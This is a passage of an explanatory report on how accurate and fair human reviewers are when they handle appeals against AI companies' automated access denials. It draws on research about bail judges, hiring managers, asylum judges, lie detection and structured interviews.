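Feldman and colleagues would let an institution sponsor an independent researcher and take responsibility for them. They would also treat a refusal to sponsor as a possible sign of risk. That seems unfair to people who lack academic contacts, since a university may decline just to avoid the work.

### The broken-leg argument

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl described when a person should overrule a formula. If a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but somebody then learns that he has just broken his leg, the sensible prediction is that he will stay at home. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have affected the data behind it.

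In Meehl's example, a broken leg justifies overriding a formula's prediction that a man will go to the cinema that evening, because anyone can verify the injury and it would obviously keep him home. A reviewer's feeling that an applicant sounds trustworthy can't be verified in this way, and its effect on the outcome isn't obvious. Meehl did not champion intuition, and *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) recounts how researchers since his 1954 work have repeatedly found that simple formulas often predict better than experts. Reviewers can also see exceptions where there are none, so it also matters how often they are wrong when they overrule an algorithm.

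A client's confirmation of a penetration test is a good example of a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the automated screener has no way to take into account. But if many testers send such confirmations, the provider can add a form for them and have software check them routinely. Human reviewers keep their advantage longest with facts that the form's designers didn't anticipate.

### A test for human expertise

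In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test for whether experts use information that an algorithm lacks. Comparing the experts' accuracy with the algorithm's cannot settle this, because an expert may know something important but weigh everything else badly, and so be less accurate overall.

Let X stand for everything the algorithm has about a case, Ŷ for the expert's decision and Y for what actually happened. If the expert adds nothing to X, then among cases with the same X, the expert's decision gives no further clue to the outcome. Statisticians write this as

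Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

which means that Y and Ŷ are independent once X is known. The test tries to show that this statement is false:

1. Pair up cases that have the same X, or as nearly the same as possible.
2. Count the expert's mistakes in these cases.
3. Toss a coin for each pair, and on heads swap the expert's two decisions. Count the mistakes again.
4. Repeat the third step many times. If the shuffled decisions almost never do as well as the real ones, luck is a poor explanation for the expert's success.

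Both cases in an identical pair have the same values of X, the algorithm's inputs, so better reasoning about X could not tell them apart. An expert who consistently tells them apart must be using information outside X. The test therefore detects the use of additional information, and an expert who relied only on X would fail it, however well they reasoned.

Alur and colleagues tried the test on 3,617 emergency-room patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whom to admit to hospital. A standard risk score uses nine facts, including blood pressure and pulse. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor had to return to hospital within 30 days.

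The doctors were right in 55% of cases, while admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been right in 79%. The doctors were far more cautious, and admitted 99% of the patients who needed admission, against 73% under that rule. But admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have admitted 98% of those patients and still been right slightly more often than the doctors.

The researchers then matched 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. Most pairs were uninformative because both patients had the same outcome or the doctors had made the same decision about both. In the 44 informative pairs, the doctors had admitted the right patient 42 times and the wrong one twice. If the doctors had no information beyond those nine facts, they should have been right about half the time, and a split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in a billion tries.

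The doctors could examine their patients and ask, for example, whether they took blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but are not part of the score. The result is strong evidence that the doctors knew something useful, but only 44 of the 1,000 pairs were informative, so it does not show that their knowledge changed many decisions.

In their 2024 paper, Alur and colleagues extended the idea from identical patients to groups of patients whom a whole class of simple algorithms could barely tell apart. They sorted the patients into seven such groups and found that the doctors' decisions still helped to predict outcomes. They also proved how much an expert can add. In any group, a prediction based on the expert's decision has a lower average squared error than any algorithm in the class, by at least

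4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α

The covariance Cov(Y, Ŷ) measures how closely the expert's decisions follow the outcomes within the group, and α is a limit on how closely any of the algorithms can follow them. If the result is zero or negative, the formula does not guarantee any improvement. A provider could use this to send reviewers only the kinds of case in which they have proved useful. But an expert could succeed in these groups because they have more information or because they reason in a way the simple algorithms cannot, so this version no longer distinguishes new evidence from better judgement.

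### What an AI company would need to run the test

An AI company would have to save exactly what its screener used for each denial, including the score, the prompts and the account history at that moment. It would also need each reviewer's decision and, separately, the truth about the user.

The hardest part is establishing the correct answer in each case. The hospital researchers could see what happened to patients the doctors sent home, but a company learns little about a user it keeps out. Restoring an account also changes what the user can do next, and the 2023 test does not account for decisions that affect the outcome. The company could avoid both problems by asking whether the user met its rules at the time of the denial. A second team could investigate this for a random sample of appeals, including those the first reviewer rejected, without knowing that reviewer's decisions.

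Finding pairs would be difficult too, because two conversations are almost never identical. Alur and colleagues note that cases can be matched on an algorithm's prediction, so the company could pair users who received the same score from its screener. A positive result would then show that reviewers add information beyond the score, though they might do so by reading the prompts more carefully, without any new facts.

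To measure the value of new evidence, the company could give the same appeals to two groups of reviewers. One group would see only the original file, and the other would also see what the user had sent. If the second group were right much more often, the company should spend its money on collecting and verifying evidence. If both groups were equally accurate, and more accurate than the screener, the company should improve how the screener evaluates the files it already has.

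Reviewers should also write down which fact decided the case. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, proves that records of cases, actions and results cannot by themselves show whether people are using expertise to choose their actions. The researchers therefore used the advisers' written notes about students. For an AI company, a note such as "client confirmed the contract by phone" would be enough to show that the reviewer overturned a denial because of new evidence, rather than simply disagreeing with the screener.

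## How accurate and how fair are human reviewers?

No AI company appears to have published a study of how often the people who review its access denials are right. Anthropic's totals show how many bans it overturned, but not whether reviewers restored the right accounts. The closest evidence comes from other fields, mainly courts and hiring. In the best studies, most people who overrule an algorithm make its decisions worse, while a minority improve on them. The outcome can also depend heavily on which reviewer gets the case.

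### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) showed that an algorithm can decide who stays in jail before trial substantially better than a US bail judge working alone. It left open whether a judge who sees the algorithm's advice, and may reject it, does better than the algorithm.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with a recommendation to release or detain and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommended detention for about 16% of defendants, and the judges released 54% of those people anyway. They also rejected 12% of its recommendations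 to release.

The judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher than the algorithm's decisions would have at the same release rates. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% chose which cases to overrule no better than random. About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm, in both accuracy and fairness.

The better judges had much the same demographics, politics and experience as the others, but far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. Both groups used the facts in the algorithm in similar ways, but they seem to have differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the weaker judges gave much more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better ones gave more to mental health, drug use and money. The weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address.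 After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they jailed more unrelated low-risk defendants, and misconduct did not detectably fall.

A reviewer at an AI company could react the same way. If a restored account was used in a serious cyberattack, reviewers might reject appeals from honest penetration testers for weeks afterward.

The study is more relevant to routine approval of a machine's decisions than to appeals, because the judges usually made up their minds from the report before the hearing. The hearing lasted less than five minutes, the judges rarely asked the defendant anything, and defence lawyers added little.

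The harm a poor reviewer does also depends on how accurate the screener is. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million users, 49,950 of the 58,950 people denied were legitimate. A reviewer who tossed a coin for each of them would restore about 25,000 legitimate users and 4,500 misusers. If restoring a misuser does four times as much harm as restoring a legitimate user does good, this reviewer does more good than harm. If it does 1,000 times as much, the reviewer does far more harm than good. A company can't conclude from the bail study that its own reviewers make things worse unless its screener is about as good as the bail algorithm.

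### Nobody sees what the people turned away would have done

A court finds out whether a released defendant returns to court, but not whether a jailed one would have. AI companies have the same problem, because they can see only how restored accounts are used.

Comparing reviewers by their failure rates can therefore mislead. Suppose one reviewer restores access for 100 of 1,000 appellants, and 5 of those 100 later misuse the service. A second reviewer restores access for 400 of a similar 1,000, and 32 of those 400 later misuse it. The second reviewer's failure rate is higher (8% against 5%), but that reviewer also accepted many more doubtful cases. If the first reviewer had restored access for 400 people, their failure rate might have been even higher than 8%.

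Angelova and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

difference = M(judge) − M(algorithm)

M(judge) is the misconduct rate among the people the judge released. M(algorithm) is the rate there would have been if the algorithm had released the same number of people, starting with the lowest scores. A positive difference means the judge chose whom to release less well than the algorithm would have. The difference is zero for a judge who ranks defendants in the same order as the algorithm, even if the judge is more lenient.

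Some of the people the algorithm would have released were in jail, so no one could observe how they would have behaved if released. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that none or all of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved.

The researchers narrowed this range using the court's rota, which assigned judges to defendants more or less at random, so that judges on comparable shifts saw a similar mix of people. Some judges released nearly everyone below a certain score, so misconduct among those defendants was close to what it would have been if everyone below that score had been released. The researchers fitted a line through the judges' results, extended it to a release rate of 100%, and repeated this for many scores. The estimates depend on extending the line correctly, but several other ways of extending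 it gave similar results.

An AI company could copy the first step by assigning appeals to its reviewers at random. The second step would be harder because a company may never notice careful misuse, whereas a court records a missed hearing. The method also requires some reviewers to restore access for nearly everyone below a given score, which a company might tolerate for suspected spammers but not for people suspected of planning a biological attack.

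### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Evidence from hiring supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that recruited for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test graded applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they preferred. The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired one applicant and passed over another with a higher grade.

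After the firms introduced the test, 445 managers made 91,000 hires. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above the average hired people who stayed in the job for 6–7% less time. Retention mattered to these firms because they paid workers for several weeks of initial training, and the median worker left after 99 days.

Hoffman and colleagues also could not observe how long rejected applicants would have stayed, so they looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired in a later one. Compared with the reds hired ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. The gap between passed-over greens and the yellows hired ahead of them was only 4%, and the estimate was imprecise. Exceptions brought no sizeable gain in output per hour at the firms that measured it, so managers do not seem to have been accepting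 shorter stays in return for faster workers.

The study was observational, and its data did not include job offers, so a manager whose best candidates all turned the job down looks like one who ignored the test. Hoffman and colleagues tried to allow for this, for example by looking only at cases with plenty of green applicants, and got similar results.

They also warn that a manager's own judgement may be more useful in skilled work, and cite research in which reviewers of scientific proposals provided information about quality that CVs and other measures did not. Deciding whether a virologist's project needs a restricted model is more like reviewing a grant than staffing a call centre, so the hiring study may be too pessimistic about vetted access. It is probably a better guide to appeals against ordinary bans, which reviewers have to decide quickly and in large numbers.

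Results in medicine are also mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which doctors had no good reason for most of their departures from guidelines on an irregular heartbeat. In another, doctors and their close relatives followed guidelines on medication less often than other people did, perhaps because they knew more.

### How much depends on who gets the case

Asylum decisions show how far trained people can disagree when they apply the same law. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed about 400,000 US decisions, including 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. Colombians who applied in Miami had a 5% chance of asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. At one regional office, the share of Chinese applicants granted asylum ranged from 0% to 68%, depending on the officer.

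A gap like this sets a minimum for the number of mistakes, even if nobody knows which applicants deserved asylum. Suppose two judges decide the same cases, and one grants a share p of them and the other a smaller share q. They must disagree on at least p − q of the cases. If each case has one right answer, one of them is wrong every time they disagree, so

average error rate of the two ≥ (p − q) ÷ 2

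For the two Miami judges, that is (0.88 − 0.05) ÷ 2, or about 42%. The calculation assumes that both saw a similar mix of Colombian cases, and their grant rates were unusually far apart. But half of the Miami judges had grant rates for Colombians more than 50% above or below the court's average.

More recent figures from TRAC, a non-profit that collects US government data, vary as widely. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reports that, over about six years, asylum grant rates ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% among immigration judges in San Francisco, and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York. These ranges aren't adjusted for differences in caseloads, and one judge may have heard many more applicants without lawyers or from safer countries. Caseloads probably don't explain everything, because TRAC's earlier *Asylum Disparities Persist, Regardless of Court Location and Nationality*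 found wide gaps between judges within many cities and for many nationalities.

A company could make its reviewers agree by telling them to reject nearly everyone, but that would not make them accurate. Immigration judges denied 94% of asylum cases in June 2026, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). Many of the judges had changed, since 279 had resigned or lost their jobs in two years. But of the 130 who had decided cases throughout the previous six years, three-quarters denied a larger share than at the start, and the increase averaged 33 percentage points. TRAC notes that policy and the kinds of case also affect these rates. Judges who deny nearly every case can rarely disagree with each other, but they may be denying many people who qualify.

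Pressure from superiors may have played a part. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Immigration judges pushed to deny asylum in new training* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Law report that officials told new judges to grant asylum only in rare circumstances. Judges also had to hear four to six cases a day, up from about three. If an AI company set its reviewers a similar quota, or let them know that managers disliked overturns, they could overturn fewer denials even if the automated screener had not improved.

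### Too much trust and too little

Reviewers with automation bias should decide differently when a machine's advice changes, even if the facts stay the same. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the advice switched from release to detention.

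Albright's results could also mean that judges followed the algorithm's recommendations because doing so was safer for them, whether or not they thought the algorithm was right. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the algorithm may expect less blame than one who ignored it. An AI company can accidentally create a similar incentive. If reviewers must write a justification for each overturn but can uphold a ban with one click, upholding is easier even for someone who doubts the screener.

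A reviewer who agrees with an automated screener may be showing automation bias, or the screener may be right, so a test for bias needs cases in which the screener was wrong. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes such a test, in which pathologists used software to tell types of liver cancer apart. Their accuracy rose when the software was right and fell when it was wrong.

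Most of the bail judges made the opposite mistake and overruled a machine without good reason. One person could make both mistakes. The judges Angelova and colleagues studied responded to the algorithm's advice but also overruled it in 18% of cases. Telling reviewers to trust the screener more, or to trust it less, would change how many denials they overturn but might not help them choose the right ones.

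### Can a human check make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green, a scholar of public policy, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that many such policies give people a task they can't perform well. The policies also do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a faulty system seem acceptable and lets the organisation using it avoid responsibility. Green argued that an agency should have to show that human oversight works before relying on it.

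Green wrote about governments, but an AI company could use appeals in the same way. It could keep a screening threshold that wrongly denies access to thousands of people and answer every complaint by pointing to the appeal form.

One reply is that an appeal differs from routine sign-off. An official who approves hundreds of machine decisions a day has no particular reason to doubt any of them, but an appellant gives the reviewer one and can supply evidence the machine never had. This fits what Angelova and colleagues found about the best judges, whose advantage seems to have come from information the algorithm did not use. They also cite research in which an algorithm's predictions made radiologists no more likely, on average, to decide correctly unless they also had contextual information.

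The weaker judges also used outside information, but it made their decisions worse. New evidence helps only if the reviewer can tell which parts of it are relevant. For example, a poor reviewer may give more weight to an eloquent letter than to a signed contract submitted in the same appeal.

The reply is therefore a good defence of appeals for the people who make them, provided that reviewers are competent. It does not answer Green's objection to the system as a whole, since most people Anthropic bans never appeal. A company that cites appeals as a reason to accept a high rate of false positives should have to show how many of them appeals correct.

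### Who appeals

Bias can affect the result before a reviewer opens a file. Suppose a screener wrongly denies 1,000 people in each of two groups. The first group has better English and easier access to legal advice, so more of its members appeal. Even if the reviewers treat everyone alike, more of the first group's denials will be overturned.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly denied | 1,000 | 1,000 |
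| Appeal | 100 | 40 |
| Regain access | 80 | 32 |
| Overturn rate | 80% | 80% |
| Share of the wrongly denied who regain access | 8% | 3.2% |

People in the first group are two and a half times as likely to get their access back, but a company that checked its reviewers for bias by comparing overturn rates would miss this, because the rates are identical. To notice the gap, the company would have to compare how often each group appeals, or review a sample of denials that nobody contested.

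Some people may not appeal because they would have to identify themselves. One expert Carter and Butchello interviewed about biological AI tools said that some scientists may hesitate to give identifying information because they fear their research interests could expose them to intimidation or funding cuts. The people with the most to fear may have legitimate reasons for their work.

### What counts as proof

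Appellants may also lack the documents that a company accepts. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy favour established, well-funded institutions. They base this warning on interviews and on experience with companies that make synthetic DNA, and did not measure how many legitimate researchers fail the tests. Digital Rights Foundation's *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026) raises a similar worry about GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model that OpenAI offers only to selected users. The foundation asks who defines a "legitimate" user and what happens to researchers outside Western institutions.

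A company's error rate doesn't measure this kind of bias, because turning away a self-employed biologist who lacks a required university email address doesn't count as an error. A human reviewer could make an exception, which is presumably why one of Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted a person to judge what users send. This is a reason to allow flexibility, but it doesn't show that people are less biased than software, since one reviewer could accept an unusual document that another would reject.

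Carter and Butchello want criteria that are flexible enough for unusual applicants but also open and consistently applied. They acknowledge that developers with little money or high staff turnover would struggle to maintain even a simple registration process. One way to make the criteria both flexible and consistent is to list in advance what reviewers may accept in place of a university address, and to update the list whenever a reviewer accepts something new, so that the others know they can accept it too.

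### How reviewers weigh the evidence

Two people can send equally good evidence and still get different answers. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that the quality of an asylum seeker's lawyer strongly affected the chance of success in the United States, as did the judge's gender and previous career. Similarly, a large company with a compliance department will write a better appeal than a student, even if neither did anything wrong.

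Language may also affect outcomes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that, since late 1999, judges in the city's immigration court had denied asylum to about 62% of people who did not speak English, compared with 51% of English speakers. The comparison doesn't adjust for nationality, legal help or the strength of the claims, so it doesn't prove that judges treated anyone worse because of their language. A lawyer told the newspaper that some of his clients could not read or write in any language but explained their cases very well through an interpreter. A company that accepts only typed statements in English might never learn how strong such cases are.

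Haste probably makes bias worse. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* suggests that bail judges are prone to relying on stereotypes because they make on-the-spot decisions with limited information and hardly any contact with the defendant. Many reviewers of account bans may work in similar conditions.

Reviewers can interpret the same kind of score differently for different people. The bias checklist describes an experiment in which judges considered imaginary defendants, sometimes with an estimate of how likely the person was to reoffend. With the estimate, the chance of prison fell from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants but rose from 45.8% to 61.2% for poorer ones.

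### Bias in the screener

Removing human reviewers would still leave the screener's own bias. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) trace discrimination by algorithms to inputs that differ systematically between people who would behave the same. For example, a screener might give lower risk scores to applicants with many publications in well-known journals. An equally trustworthy researcher in a country with little research funding would have fewer publications and therefore a higher risk score, even though the software never considered nationality.

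Arnold and colleagues measured these differences in New York City bail data and removed them. The resulting algorithms were free of this form of discrimination and predicted misconduct more accurately, because the same method corrected for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants. Software has an advantage here because one correction changes every later decision, whereas a company has to retrain its reviewers one at a time.

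The correction requires knowing which group people belong to and how they would have behaved with access, and an AI company may know neither. It may also be unwilling to ask millions of users about their race or nationality for an audit, although it could ask a sample of volunteers.

Human discretion can reduce a machine's bias or add to it. The best 10% of bail judges were fairer than the algorithm. Research on child welfare suggests that caseworkers who overrule a risk score may narrow racial gaps, but judges who overrule one have sometimes put Black defendants at a disadvantage. A company therefore has to measure how fair the automated screener is both alone and with its reviewers, because it can't infer one from the other.

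### What might make reviewers better

Public scrutiny did little to improve bail judges' decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before facing re-election, judges became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon went back to deciding as they had before. Bad publicity about a restored account might likewise make an AI company's reviewers more cautious without making them more accurate.

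Giving reviewers feedback looks more promising. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, asked people to predict whether defendants would reoffend. People did about as well as algorithms on one dataset and worse on three others, and the gap was especially large when they weren't told immediately whether each prediction was right. Reviewers at AI companies seldom learn whether their decisions were right. A company could mix in old appeals whose correct outcome it has since established, and tell reviewers whether they got them right.

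Each reviewer's overturn rate can reveal a problem, but small samples exaggerate the differences between reviewers. Anthropic's overall overturn rate for appeals was 10.6% in early 2026. If every reviewer had that same long-run rate, chance alone would put most of them between about 5% and 17% over 100 appeals, and between about 9% and 13% over 1,000. Judging accuracy takes even more data. Angelova and colleagues had about 610 cases per judge and found most of their estimates too imprecise to identify individual good judges.

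Publishing the rates is not enough to close the gaps between reviewers. TRAC has published reports on immigration judges for years, and the gaps between judges remain very large. Managers can also misuse the figures. According to the Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum*, the president removed immigration judges who had often granted asylum. A reviewer who expects the same treatment has a reason to reject good appeals. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues advised against enforced quotas and instead recommended better training and more independent appeals.

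Double review gives more information than overturn rates, because two reviewers who each overturn 10% of appeals may be restoring access to completely different people. Suppose a company gives a random sample of 500 appeals to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's decision, and the two disagree on 60, or 12%. By the same reasoning as for the Miami judges, their average error rate is at least 6%. The true rate could be much higher, since both may make the same mistake, as Michigan's staff did when they accepted the rule that averaged wages over a quarter.

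Blinding means hiding information that could mislead the reviewer. The bail judges' reports listed each defendant's race and gender, which the algorithm did not use. A company could leave such details out of an appeal file. It could also hide the screener's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a first opinion. Albright's results suggest this would change some decisions, but not that the new decisions would be more accurate. Names and institutions are harder to hide, because they are often the evidence the reviewer has to check.

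Written criteria help only if they are specific. US immigration judges all apply the same legal definition of a refugee, yet two in Miami granted asylum at rates of 5% and 88%. A rule requiring a "legitimate research purpose" would leave reviewers of AI access denials just as much room to disagree. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to concentrate on the most relevant facts the algorithm doesn't use, such as whether a defendant can afford bail, though they did not test such training. For a penetration tester's appeal, an equivalent rule would require the client to confirm the dates and the systems tested, and require reviewers to ignore the style of the letter.

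## Does interviewing the user help?

A reviewer who can't decide an appeal from the file could interview the user. People who try to judge honesty from someone's manner do little better than chance, so the reviewer can learn more by asking questions that a real penetration tester or virologist could answer and most impostors couldn't. An interview is most useful when it produces facts that the reviewer can check afterwards, such as the name of the client who ordered a security test.

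Interviews seem to be rare in decisions about access to AI. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions one in its instructions for appeals. Carter and Butchello list a phone or video call for riskier biological AI tools, but only as an optional identity check, so a developer could follow their whole framework without interviewing any users.

AI companies have published no evidence on how well interviews work in appeals, so the evidence here comes from lie-detection experiments and from hiring.

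### Judging honesty from someone's manner

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 studies in which 24,483 people without special training or equipment judged whether others were lying. They were right about 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly identified 61% of the true statements and 47% of the lies.

Experience doesn't seem to help. In 19 of the studies, experts and non-experts judged the same statements, and the experts did no better. Bond and DePaulo defined experts as people whose work exposes them to lies, including police officers, judges, psychiatrists and job interviewers.

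Seeing the speaker's face didn't help either. Judges who read a transcript did about as well as those who heard the speaker or watched a video with sound, and judges who watched a silent video did worse. This evidence suggests that a company could assess an appellant's honesty about as well from a written exchange as from a video call.

People with a strong reason to want to be believed looked less honest, whether or not they were lying. Judges believed 53% of their statements, compared with 57% for people with little at stake. With silent video, the figures were 47% and 54%. The two groups were in different studies, and the overall gap shrank to less than 2 points once Bond and DePaulo adjusted for other differences between the studies. Still, a freelancer whose income depends on an appeal has good reason to be nervous, and a reviewer could easily mistake that for guilt.

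In experiments that varied preparation time, judges found planned lies harder to tell from the truth than unplanned ones, and a banned misuser may have days to plan an appeal. People also rated their conversation partners as more truthful than outside observers did, without being significantly better at spotting lies. A reviewer who conducts an interview may therefore be too lenient, and a colleague who only reads the transcript could provide a useful second opinion.

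Some psychologists think a few people are much better than average at detecting lies. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes research by O'Sullivan and Ekman, who found that a minority of psychotherapists could quickly recognise lies about feelings, and some police officers could do so with lies about crimes. Bond and DePaulo disagreed, pointing out that accuracy of about 70% appears only for some judges or on tests with few statements, where luck is the most likely explanation. Even if O'Sullivan and Ekman are right, a company would first have to find out which of its reviewers are good at detecting lies.

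People's poor performance at detecting lies is commonly explained in two ways: they look for the wrong signs, or liars give off few reliable ones. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested both explanations and found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent. The correlation was 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. People around the world also believe that liars avoid eye contact, according to Levine (2018). An appellant who searches for English words or looks away from the camera may therefore seem dishonest even when telling the truth.

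### What a verdict of "seems honest" is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence should change a reviewer's mind. It is how much more often a given result occurs among legitimate users than among misusers:

likelihood ratio = share of legitimate users with the result ÷ share of misusers with the result

A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is worthless, because both groups produce it equally often. To apply the ratio, the reviewer expresses the chance that the user is legitimate as odds and multiplies:

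odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose 10% of appellants are legitimate, which gives odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Judges in Bond and DePaulo's studies believed 61% of truths and 53% of lies, so a judgment that someone seems honest has a likelihood ratio of 0.61 ÷ 0.53, or about 1.15. Multiplying 0.111 by 1.15 gives odds of 0.128, a probability of about 11%. If the user seems honest in the interview, the chance that they are legitimate rises by about one percentage point.

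Now suppose the reviewer checks a document instead, and assume that 80% of legitimate users pass but only 4% of misusers do. The ratio of these pass rates is 20, which raises the odds that a user who passes is legitimate to 2.22, or a probability of about 69%. The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 appellants.

| Result | Legitimate users (100) | Misusers (900) | Share with this result who are legitimate |
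|---|---|---|---|
| Seems honest | 61 | 477 | 11% |
| Seems dishonest | 39 | 423 | 8% |
| Passes the document check | 80 | 36 | 69% |
| Fails the document check | 20 | 864 | 2% |

A reviewer who restored everyone who seemed honest would let in 477 misusers and still turn away 39 legitimate users. To go from 10% certainty to the 80% suggested earlier for ordinary accounts, a reviewer would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 36. Even 25 interviewers who independently found the user honest would fall just short of that. Real interviewers share the same stereotypes about liars, so their judgments wouldn't be independent and their agreement would be even weaker evidence.

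A reviewer's impression of an appellant's honesty is not much more useful when most appellants are honest. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million users, about 85% of the people denied were legitimate. If the same were true of appellants, judging that one seemed dishonest would lower the chance that they were legitimate only to about 82%, which is still high enough to restore an ordinary account. The impression should change a reviewer's decision only if the other evidence already put the case very close to the threshold for restoring access.

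The usefulness of the document check depends on how hard the documents are to forge. If 20% of misusers could pass it, the ratio would fall from 20 to 4, and a pass would raise the probability to only about 31%. Confirming a contract with the client guards against forgery better than just reading it.

### How a free-ranging conversation can do harm

An interview that adds little does no harm if the reviewer ignores it. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) tested whether people do ignore useless interviews. In the study, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interviewed another student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's grade average for one semester. The interviewers also learned the student's earlier average, which the researchers told them was the best statistical predictor available. Most of them then also predicted the semester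 average of a second student whom they hadn't interviewed.

The predictions correlated with the real grades at 0.31 after an interview and 0.61 without one. An interviewer who ignored the conversation and relied only on the earlier grade average would have done better, with a correlation of 0.65. Dana and colleagues attribute the harm to dilution, in which irrelevant information leads people to rely less on good information.

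In some interviews, the student being interviewed stopped answering truthfully halfway through and gave yes-or-no answers according to a rule based on letters in the question, which made the answers essentially random. The interviewers who heard these answers rated what they had learned roughly as highly as interviewers who received honest answers, apparently because people can build a coherent story from almost anything.

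*Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2012), an earlier version of the paper, describes a second experiment, in which 64 students watched recorded interviews instead of conducting them. The researchers then told the students that half of the recordings contained random answers. Of the 32 students who had watched a random one, 19 thought it was genuine. Interviews did not make predictions worse in this experiment, largely because predictions made without an interview were also poor. They did make predictions worse when the researchers pooled both experiments. In a third experiment, participants preferred a random interview to no interview.

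Dana and colleagues also describe a job candidate who impressed a panel by staying calm after arriving 25 minutes late. She was calm because she had the wrong time and thought she was early, but none of the interviewers asked a question that would have revealed this. A reviewer could similarly read an appellant's calm as a sign of innocence or, just as easily, of practice at lying.

Predicting grades is different from deciding whether a client authorised an attack on its network. The students also had an unusually good predictor for the interviews to dilute, whereas a reviewer with a nearly empty file has little evidence to dilute. The danger is greater when the file already contains decisive evidence. A reviewer who has a confirmed contract and then chats with the user about the user's career may give the contract too little weight. Writing down what the documents show before the call would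 guard against this.

### Why fixed questions work better

In a structured interview, interviewers ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers by the same standard. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues reanalysed decades of research on how well hiring methods predict job performance. They estimated a correlation of 0.42 for structured interviews, the highest average of any method they compared, and 0.19 for unstructured ones.

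The older standard estimates were 0.51 and 0.38. Researchers can measure job performance only among people who have the job, and those people usually differ from one another less than applicants do. This makes the measured correlation too low, so analysts adjust it upward. Sackett and colleagues argued that analysts had applied large adjustments from studies of applicants to studies of existing employees, where such adjustments were rarely justified. About 80% of the studies were of existing employees.

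Oh, Le, and Roth replied that the adjustment can matter for existing employees too. Sackett and colleagues agreed that it can, but only under conditions they thought uncommon, such as when a firm had hired a tenth or fewer of its applicants by a method very similar to the one under study. The dispute matters little for the design of an appeal, because structured interviews do better on both sets of estimates.

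*Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023), another reply to Sackett and colleagues, raises the possibility that the gap may have as much to do with what interviewers ask as with the fixed format. Methods closely tied to a particular job, such as job knowledge tests and work samples, were among the best predictors overall. For an appeal, this suggests asking about the disputed work. A reviewer could ask a penetration tester how they agreed the limits of the test with the client, and what they would do if they found a flaw outside those limits. Someone with security experience would have to judge the answers.

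Good answers show that a person knows the trade, but not that the client gave permission, and an experienced criminal could answer just as well. The questions would have a high likelihood ratio against ignorant impostors but a ratio close to 1 against skilled attackers, who are usually more dangerous. The figure of 0.42 also describes how well interviews predict job performance, not honesty. It is an average, and Sackett and colleagues stress that results vary considerably between settings, so a company would have to test its own questions.

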